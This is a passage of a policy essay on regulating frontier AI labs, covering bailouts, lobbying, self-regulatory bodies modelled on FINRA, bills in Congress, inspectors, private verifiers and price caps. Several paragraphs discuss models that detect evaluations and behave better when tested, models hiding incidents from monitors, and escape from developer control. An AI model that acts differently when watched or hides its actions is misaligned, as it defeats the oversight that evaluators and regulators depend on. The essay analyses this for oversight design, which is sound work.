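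The largest known guarantee so far comes from a private company, Nvidia, which profits when OpenAI's data centres fill up with its chips. Nvidia offered to back a site in Ohio, then cut its commitment from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, as Patrizio (2026) reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. By late October, its guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, including as much as $105 billion for OpenAI-related construction, but it had paid nothing, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Nvidia has a reason to limit its exposure because its own money is at stake, whereas a government under pressure to keep an industry growing might be less careful.

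Investors may expect a rescue even if nobody has promised one. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, puts AI investment in 2026 at nearly $1 trillion and worries that investors are counting on a bailout like the one in 2008. He wants Congress to rule out a bailout now. Such a promise is hard to keep, because a government that refuses help in advance may still give it once banks and pension funds are about to lose money.

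Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that less visible help has already begun. They use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules or protection from competition. They count a large bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 as covert because it would make data centres easier to build. This stretches the word "bailout", since faster permits help a healthy company as much as a failing one and don't commit taxpayers to cover anyone's losses. They have a stronger complaint about the Securities and Exchange Commission, which exempted certain data-centre debt from some of its rules. They say this makes it easier to spread risky debt through the financial system. The more widely investors hold that debt, the harder it would be for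 a government to let a large lab fail.

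## Who would shape the rules for AI: lobbying and industry-funded regulators

AI labs' influence over a government partly determines whether it would rescue a failing lab or let one charge its customers for idle chips. AI companies have spent heavily on politics since 2025. Their spending is fairly easy to trace, but nobody has yet shown how much it has changed policy.

### Lobbying, elections and jobs

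Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI at least once that year, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. A lobbyist who raised AI once for a hospital counts the same as one who works full-time for OpenAI, so the figure is a better measure of how many industries care about AI than of the labs' power.

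OpenAI and Anthropic still spend much less on lobbying than the big technology companies. Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025, more than any other company (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*). In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $6 million, partly on topics like child safety, and Google spent $3.6 million (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Anthropic spent $1.97 million that quarter and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, a record for each (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's total was less than 2 cents per $100 of its revenue that quarter, so it could afford to spend far more.

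Much more money went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the November 2026 elections. Most of the visible spending came from two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

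AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

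These defeats don't prove the money was wasted. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Money spent on a candidate who is sure to win can't change the result, but it might make the winner more willing to listen. Any such effect would show up in Congress from 2027.

People also move between the labs and government. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. A government that wants people who understand frontier models has few places to find them besides the labs. Two careers can't show whether the prospect of a job at a lab affects officials' decisions, and there seems to be no study of AI officials like Cohen's study of votes at the Federal Communications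 Commission.

Research on AI companies' influence relies mostly on opinion. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The interviews took place before most of the spending described here, and they can't show that any policy changed because of industry pressure.

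### Labs that ask for regulation

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law that would require outside testing of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. David Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

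Suppose complying with an AI law costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion, but 40% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. The law would then protect the lab from competition even if it also made AI safer.

But the start-up pays for compliance only if the law applies to it, and in June Amodei had proposed mandatory testing only for models above a compute threshold. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in compute, so compliance costs would hardly keep anyone out.

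Sacks's objection therefore depends on where the threshold is and who can move it. Because training keeps getting more efficient, a law covering every model above a certain level of ability would gradually reach much smaller companies. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, cites a rate of progress at which a model that costs $1 billion in compute today could be matched for about $37 million in three years. If the threshold were a fixed amount of compute instead, that equally capable model could escape testing. So someone has to keep adjusting the threshold, and the established labs would gain if it covered their smaller rivals.

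Amodei says he wants regulation because the evidence of danger has changed. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had supported only transparency laws in 2025 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and an early law might have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. By mid-2026 AI models had shown they could threaten cybersecurity, and he wanted binding tests like those for aircraft. He also worried about giving either companies or governments too much power over AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead lets Anthropic do more to raise the industry's standards but also speeds up the race.

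Critics on the left also object to labs writing the rules, though they want more regulation than Sacks does. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his September proposals would benefit Anthropic. For example, a law requiring every lab to run the tests that Anthropic already runs would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. As with utility law, benefiting a company doesn't by itself make such a law bad.

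Karpf has a more specific objection to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators who would work inside the labs. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earns $80,000 for similar work will eventually want one of them. Karpf also doubted that evaluators could do much without government enforcement. Amodei's November plan would require evaluators by law, which answers the second objection but doesn't close the pay gap.

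The best evidence for the critics is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect any private evaluators, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft let them certify themselves. The draft also required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic said it would revise the part about state laws.

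Anthropic had a reason besides profit to want a court involved, because the Commerce Department had forced it to disable a model. But that doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves. By November Amodei was again asking for strong government powers. He may have been responding to the criticism, or the draft may have shown what Anthropic would privately settle for.

Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Thomas objects that labs will discount the risk of a catastrophe that would bankrupt them anyway. If a lab worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a fifth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Liability would work better for smaller and more common harms.

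### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Thomas's alternative, first published in April 2026, is a body in which labs regulate each other under government supervision. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that every American securities broker has to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or ban them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

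An industry-funded AI regulator would deal with risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, not prices. Thomas argues that it would stop labs from cutting back on safety to keep up with each other, because the same rules would bind all of them. It could update technical rules in months, and would be exempt from antitrust law so that competitors could cooperate on safety. One rule he suggests would require labs to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety, which would have the same weakness as the medical loss ratio in health insurance.

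The idea spread quickly. In June Google proposed a body structured like FINRA, which it called a "FARO". In July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Labs would at first share new models with it up to 30 days before release, and passing its tests could later become compulsory. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) then added many details missing from the other plans and changed parts of his own earlier plan.

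| | Thomas, April | Hassabis, July | Thomas, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The labs, through fees | Mostly industry | Compute providers, through a levy |
| Who sits on the board | One member per lab, plus independent members | Independent experts and open-source representatives | Members elected by the labs, plus a majority of independents |
| Who writes the rules or tests | Committees that can include lab staff | The body, at first in consultation with labs | The body's own staff, helped by staff on loan from labs |
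| Who supervises | A new federal agency | The federal government | An agency built from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre |

Thomas's levy would make the regulator less dependent on any one lab. If the regulator hired 200 engineers at $1 million a year each, roughly what he thinks good ones cost, a levy of 0.1% on $200 billion of compute spending would cover their pay. But Google would be one of the largest payers, because it sells compute as well as developing models. Industry funding has a precedent in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, although Congress decides how much it may spend. The source of the money matters less than whether the labs could cut the regulator's budget after a decision they disliked. Thomas would limit this danger by writing a minimum and maximum levy into the law.

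The board is a weaker protection than it looks. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, and Thomas wants independents to outnumber the labs' members by two or three. With either margin, if the labs' members vote together, they need only two independents to win. A majority of the labs' members would also have to approve each new independent. Thomas includes this veto so that the industry will respect the board, but it could also keep out the most sceptical candidates. The supervisor could reject candidates too, and could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one.

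Thomas says another advantage of a private board is that the president couldn't dismiss its members. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A regulator that the White House can pressure might punish a lab for political reasons or go easy on a friendly one, so keeping the industry off the board wouldn't by itself make a regulator impartial.

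By early December 2026, no law had created any such body. In September, the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

### How well has FINRA worked?

FINRA had operating revenue of $1.62 billion in 2024, including $959 million in regulatory fees from its members. It has the money and legal power that voluntary AI safety bodies lack, but it has not always used them. According to Tech Trenches, the law professor Andrew Tuch read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 sanctioned investment bankers, none of them punished for work on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure.

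Three sanctions a year is very few for a period that includes the financial crisis, although the count doesn't measure how many bankers broke the rules, and the SEC can bring its own cases. The finding is more relevant to AI than FINRA's record with small brokers, because the large investment banks, like the AI labs, are a small group of powerful firms with highly paid specialists.

An earlier scandal involved FINRA's predecessor, the dealers' own association, which was supposed to police them on the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when competition might have cut it to 12.5 cents. The SEC responded by requiring more public members on the association's board. Thomas reasonably treats the episode as a lesson for a new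 body, but it also weakens his argument that labs would want the regulator to scrutinise their competitors, since the dealers were competitors too.

Defenders of industry involvement reply that the people who know how to test a frontier model mostly work for the labs. Tech Trenches answers that a regulator can hire those people, pay them with public money and bind them with conflict-of-interest rules. Thomas agrees that this is possible in theory, but says Congress doesn't pass laws that let civil servants earn $1 million a year, whereas it has repeatedly created self-regulatory bodies that can pay market wages. He is probably right about Congress. That supports letting the regulator pay high salaries, but it doesn't follow that labs should also vote on the rules or help design the tests.

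### Do the conditions for capture hold?

Frontier labs fit Stigler's account of capture at least as well as utilities do. Thomas expects an AI self-regulator to have perhaps a dozen members, few enough to organise easily. They would also have a lot at stake in single decisions. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is about $5.5 billion every 30 days. If a new model would raise sales by a tenth, delaying it by 30 days would cost the company around $550 million in revenue, almost three times the yearly pay of 200 engineers at the regulator. Anthropic might recover some of those sales later or lose them to a rival.

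The labs also know much more about their systems than anyone outside does. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, according to Axios reporting that VandeHei and Allen cite. The public can't check whether they are right. A utility commission can at least compare one company's substations with another's, but an AI regulator would have to judge systems that only their developers have used. Because few people are qualified to do this, many of the regulator's staff would have worked for a lab or would hope to work for one.

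However, unlike a monopoly utility, a lab has competitors who understand its business. If a proposed rule favours one lab, another has the money and expertise to explain why. The two super PAC networks spent millions on opposite sides of the same primary, and Meta, which has released powerful open-weight models, has different interests from labs that keep their models closed. A rival can also reveal information about costs or risks, just as the price Detroit Edison paid for coal showed how much ComEd was overpaying.

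This protection is weaker when the labs agree. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. Their agreement may well be good for safety, but it shows they can act together. They could also agree on easy tests or rules that burden newcomers, and the Nasdaq dealers' record suggests rivalry wouldn't always stop them.

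Public attention could make capture harder. In an October survey, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter AI regulation (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*). In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes AI leaders as a growing political liability. In Peltzman's model, a regulator facing this much voter anger would favour the industry less.

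But most of this anger is about jobs and data centres. It will probably affect whether Congress passes a law more than how a standards body chooses its tests or adjusts its threshold. A monthly electricity bill reminded Georgia's voters of their utility commission, but the public might not notice a weak safety test until something went wrong.

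## Regulatory designs that might avoid the distortions

Regulators could still miss a weak safety test, whatever else they control. An electricity regulator can count the minutes customers spend without power, but nobody has a comparable measure of how safe an AI model is.

In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, including the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

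Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model recognised 96% of tests and misbehaved in only 0.1% of those it recognised, but misbehaved 5% of the time in real use and in the remaining tests. Evaluators would see misbehaviour about 0.3% of the time, and the rate in real use would be about 17 times as high. A model that wonders whether it is being tested may not behave any differently, but evaluators would have trouble finding out, because they would need to observe it when it was sure that nobody was testing it.

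### Safety rules with no control of profits

A government can regulate safety and leave a lab's prices alone. The lab then has no rate base to enlarge, so regulation gives it no reason to prefer chips to researchers, or owning chips to renting them. But a lab with no close rivals could still charge monopoly prices, and the prize for winning the race would be as large as before.

Three proposals in Congress take this approach. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

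| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the labs | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Government safety standards, with power to block a release | Approval before any advanced model's release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal standards |

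The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor. An outline in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and leaves states free to pass stronger laws. The discussion draft, which the sponsors released on 2 December, would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit either how fast a lab's capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them.

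Compute is one of those inputs, so this power could address surplus compute directly, which no rule about prices or returns would do. Compute is also much easier to measure than safety. But a limit on inputs gets looser as methods improve. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, a fixed amount of compute would do in 18 months what takes almost five times as much today. Most of the Act's measures would take that long to start, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

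*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which has since changed, on 23 July, seven weeks after a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, auditors under the earlier draft would check whether a lab followed its own safety framework and whether its precautions were adequate. The first check is easier but can reward modest promises. A lab that promises 50 tests and runs 45 has broken its framework, while one that promises ten and runs ten has kept to it. Only a judgement about adequacy would take into account that the first lab ran more tests. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to have the government, rather than the companies, set the standards.

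Amodei's November plan has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a lab produces a new generation every six months and the wait adds 75 days, progress slows by about 30%, or by less if the lab uses the wait for tests it would have run anyway. The law would also have to define "much stronger". If a ten-point gain on some index triggered the wait, a lab could avoid it by advancing nine points at a time.

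Evidence about safety is often inconclusive, so a lot depends on whether a lab can release a model that nobody has proved safe or dangerous. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays unreleased until the lab gets approval. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would work almost the opposite way. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A finding like METR's, that a report can't rule out misalignment, might be enough to delay a model under the MONITOR Act but would fall far short of what Anthropic's draft requires to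 block one. Hashim argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is.

Requiring approval makes the regulator more likely to hold back a safe and useful model. It also means that a slow regulator delays releases. Five labs with six major releases a year each would need 30 evaluations a year. If each evaluation takes a team eight weeks, the regulator needs at least five teams working all year, and more when several labs release models at once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework with the opposite default, in which a developer may release its model if CAISI misses a deadline. Such a test constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to finish it, so a lab that wanted weaker oversight could lobby to cut the agency's budget without changing the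 law.

### Inspectors assigned to each company

A test before release also comes late, since a lab may have been using the model for its own research for months. After release, labs update their models almost every week (Ball 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*), so the model customers use may differ from the one evaluators tested.

Bank regulators handle a similar problem with continuous supervision. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Supervisors read internal reports, some daily, and meet with managers. They can ask for almost any document, and the bank can't predict what they will examine next. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps resident inspectors at power plants. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators could do this job at AI labs. They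 would want to see logs of how models behave inside the lab, the reasoning models write down as they work, and unreleased models.

This kind of supervision avoids the delay of a rate case and makes it harder for a lab to prepare for one known test. It would also be cheap. Twenty supervisors at each of six labs, each earning $1 million a year so that the pay competes with the labs' salaries, would cost $120 million a year, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

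Supervisors can check whether a lab's own methods would catch a problem, even though they still can't measure safety as a single number. For instance, they might secretly plant a forbidden action in a model's logs and see whether the lab's monitors detect it. METR's review suggests that access to unpublished evidence matters, because examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence indicated.

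The main danger is capture, because supervisors use a lot of discretion and work closely with the people they oversee. An agency can reduce this risk by rotating supervisors between labs every few years, but it then loses some of their knowledge of each company.

Supervisors also need the power and the will to act. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors have serious government penalties behind them. Even the threat of penalties isn't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The bank was too small for the Federal Reserve's most intensive supervision, but its supervisors had found many of the problems and didn't force it to fix them in time.

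### Private verifiers with a government licence

Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough. He proposes that the government license several private bodies, which would check whether a lab meets a heightened standard of care. Labs could choose whether to join. Those that did would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest a compulsory version, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and each company must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

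In both plans, verifiers compete, which gives them a reason to invent better and cheaper tests, but they could also compete by being lenient. For example, a lab might expect misuse claims to cost it $300 million a year. A strict verifier's requirements would cost $200 million a year and a lenient one's $50 million, and either certificate would protect the lab from all the claims. The lab would save $100 million a year with the strict verifier and $250 million with the lenient one. With the lenient certificate, it would also have less reason to prevent misuse than it had with no certificate, because it would no longer pay for the harm.

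Ball's paper includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and his plan doesn't necessarily conflict with the SAFE AI Act's liability rules. Ball would protect labs from claims over what their customers do, while the Act would make labs liable for what their models do unprompted. A law could include both rules, although courts would have to decide which one applied to an accident.

Verifiers have more reason to be lenient when labs choose and pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims already depend on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund assessors. Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This doesn't solve the problem, because an evaluator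 that gives a bad result can still lose next year's contract. With only about six frontier labs, losing one as a client could mean losing a sixth of its business.

There is good experimental evidence that changing who picks the auditor helps. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

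A government could easily copy the random assignment and central funding. The repeat measurements are harder to copy, because a second team at a smokestack can tell whether the first one lied, while two honest teams can reach different conclusions about an AI model. So a licensing agency would need much of the same expertise as a government that tested the models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch.

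A private safety-auditing industry may develop even without a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If labs choose those auditors themselves, a later law could end up licensing verifiers that already depend on the labs for their income.

### Comparing labs' safety results

A regulator could extend yardstick competition from costs to safety, and so reward safety without deciding what level of it is achievable. For example, it could pay or charge each lab according to

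payment = amount per incident × (average incidents at the other labs − the lab's own incidents)

An incident is a harmful event as defined by the regulator, counted over a given amount of use. The table shows the payments at $10 million per incident.

| Lab | Its incidents | Average of the other two | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8.5 | receives $45m |
| B | 6 | 7.5 | receives $15m |
| C | 11 | 5 | pays $60m |

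The payments add up to zero, so the scheme needs no public money. A lab gains $10 million from every incident it prevents, whether through better training, more staff or more chips. The scheme pays no return on capital and gives the lab no reason to favour one kind of safety work over another.

But labs find most incidents themselves. Lab C might have caught 11 of its 12 incidents, while Lab A caught only 4 of its 16. Lab A would then receive $45 million for detecting fewer of its incidents. The regulator could correct for this by planting fake incidents and seeing how many each lab reports. If Lab A reports 25 out of 100, it catches about a quarter of incidents, so the 4 it reported imply a total of about 16. But this works only if real incidents are as easy to spot as fake ones, and the most important incidents may be harder to spot because the model is hiding what it does.

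Relative payments also don't penalize the industry for a danger that all the labs share. If incidents doubled at every lab because they had all adopted the same risky training method, the labs' payments would still add up to zero.

Catastrophes are too rare to be a basis for comparing labs. If six labs ran for ten years without one, that record would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of about 5% per lab per year. Comparisons would therefore be most useful for common problems, such as leaked customer data, and might draw labs' attention away from rarer, worse ones.

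### A price cap with a safety floor

If the government also wanted to limit prices, it could use a price cap. The lab would then earn nothing by enlarging a rate base, but it could increase its profit by cutting safety work.

A price cap removes one reason for a lab to spend money on safety, although even an unregulated lab keeps what it saves by cutting that spending. Suppose better protection against hackers costs a lab 30 cents per million tokens, and customers would pay 50 cents more for it. Without a cap, the lab can add the protection, raise its price and make 20 cents. With a cap, it can't raise the price, so it loses 30 cents unless the protection attracts enough new customers. The cap makes less difference to dangers that fall on strangers, such as a biological weapon, because customers won't pay much to prevent those anyway.

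The regulator would therefore need a floor of safety requirements that a lab must meet whatever the cost. These should be results or specific precautions, since a required share of spending would bring back the problems of the medical loss ratio. The regulator also has to decide who pays when the requirements change. A lab has a reason to overstate the new cost if it can add that cost to its price, and a reason to lobby against every new requirement if it can't. As a sensible compromise, the regulator might raise the cap by an estimate of what the requirement costs an efficient lab, though the estimate would depend on information from the labs.

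It's also unclear what the regulator should cap. Under a limit of $10 per million tokens, a lab could earn 20% more from the same customers by releasing a model that uses 20% more tokens to do the same work. A cap on the price of a completed task would prevent this, but tasks vary much more than kilowatt-hours do. The regulator would have to guess how fast prices should fall in order to set X, the percentage by which the cap drops each year after adjusting for inflation. AI prices have fallen so fast that British Telecom's X of 3 would hardly constrain any lab, but an X of 60 might bankrupt one if progress slowed or chips became scarce.

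### Equal access and separate businesses

Sitaraman and Narechania propose equal-access rules and separation of business lines, which address a lab's power over other companies. Full separation would end the overcharging between a lab and a cloud affiliate and remove the lab's reason to favour its own applications.

A regulator that didn't want to break up companies could use a margin test. Say a lab charges software companies $10 per million tokens and also sells its own coding assistant for $50 a month. If a typical subscriber uses 6 million tokens a month, a rival that buys the lab's tokens pays $60 for them and can't match the lab's price without losing money. The test would require the lab's retail price to cover what a rival pays for tokens plus the other costs of running an assistant. The regulator would need data on token use and those other costs, but it wouldn't need a rate base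 or an allowed return.

The lab could pass this test by raising the price of its assistant to $80, which protects rivals but costs customers an extra $30 a month. The rule can help customers in the longer run if rivals survive and compete, but it doesn't limit the price of the underlying model.

Separation also has drawbacks. Google can design chips and models together, and a lab learns from how people use its applications. Two separate companies with market power may also each add a markup, making the final price higher than a single company would charge. These losses are hard to measure in advance, and courts would find it difficult to reunite the companies if the separation turned out to be a mistake.

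A duty to serve everyone could conflict with safety, too. A lab should be able to refuse a customer it suspects of planning cyberattacks, so the duty needs an exception. The lab could then refuse to serve a competitor by claiming that the competitor's product was unsafe. A regulator would have to review such refusals quickly, because a start-up that waits a year for access to a model may not survive.

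### A public alternative

A government could also offer its own AI service to compete with private labs. If the public service charged what it cost to run, the labs couldn't charge much more for the same quality. No commission would need to set their prices, and the government would learn from its own accounts what AI services cost. This is the idea behind Sitaraman and Narechania's public cloud.

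A public service limits private companies' prices only if it is a good enough substitute. In September 2025 Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Apertus shows that public institutions can train a useful model, but it was never close to the frontier. Judging by Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026, matching a leading lab would have cost about $18 billion a year for compute alone, and labs' costs have risen quickly since. Running existing open-weight models on public computers would be far cheaper. That could help schools, hospitals and researchers with ordinary tasks, but a lab with a much better model could still charge a high price for it.

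Managers of a public lab wouldn't earn a profit from a larger rate base, but they might overbuild for other reasons, as the government-owned networks in Australia did. Public accounts can also understate the cost of capital. If the government borrows at 4% and private investors want 10%, financing $10 billion of chips appears to cost a public lab $600 million a year less than a private one, but most of that difference reflects risk that taxpayers now carry.

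Public ownership might improve safety, since a public lab has no shareholders pressing it to release a model early. But governments have their own reasons to race, especially military ones, and a government that owned a lab would be regulating itself. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. A public lab would need a regulator that didn't report to the officials running the lab.

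### When price control would be worth its costs

The table gives a rough judgement of how serious each distortion would be at a lab with few close rivals, assuming that regulators are competent but can measure safety only about as well as they could in 2026.

| Design | Too much capital | High prices | Dealings with affiliates | Neglected safety | Capture or leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-of-return regulation | Medium | Medium | Large | Large | Large |
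| Safety rules only | Small | Large | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Assigned inspectors | Small | Large | Medium | Small to medium | Medium to large |
| Private verifiers | Small | Large | Medium | Medium | Large |
| Comparison of safety results | Small | Large | Medium | Medium to large | Small |
| Price cap with safety floor | Small | Medium | Medium | Medium to large | Medium |
| Equal access and separation | Small | Medium | Small | Large | Medium |
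| Public alternative | Medium | Medium | Small | Medium | Medium |

Several of these designs could operate together. For instance, assigned inspectors could enforce safety rules while a separate agency handled access. None of the safety designs would lower a monopoly's prices, so a government might eventually want price control as well.

Whether price control would be worthwhile depends heavily on how fast the technology is changing. Suppose a lab has sales of $100 billion a year but could cover all its costs, including a fair return, with $70 billion. Price control that removed half of the excess would save customers $15 billion. If regulation also made the lab 10% less efficient, customers would lose $7 billion of that saving. If price reviews also delayed each new model by three months while the cost of AI was halving every year, customers would lose another $13 billion, because the lab's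 costs would be three months behind where they could have been. Overall, customers would be $5 billion worse off. If costs were falling by only 5% a year, the same delay would cost customers less than $1 billion, and they would be about $7 billion better off.

Price control would be justified only if progress were slow and the lab kept its lead for several years, with open-weight models and other labs too far behind for customers to switch. The lab would also have to earn well above its cost of capital, even after allowing for the risk investors took when it could still have failed. Regulators should first have tried access rules and separation, which are easier to administer, and seen them fail. They would also need a way to check the lab's spending on compute, its largest cost, such as public prices from a competitive compute market.

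Most of these conditions didn't hold in late 2026, when several labs were competing closely and the two largest independent labs were losing money. That could change within a few years.

A government could prepare for possible price regulation by requiring labs to report compute, research and customer costs in a standard format. Regulators took decades to build such records for electricity companies. A few years of records would show whether a lab's profits came from a lasting monopoly or a brief lead. They would also give a regulator a better basis for setting a price, if it ever had to, than the lab's own forecasts.
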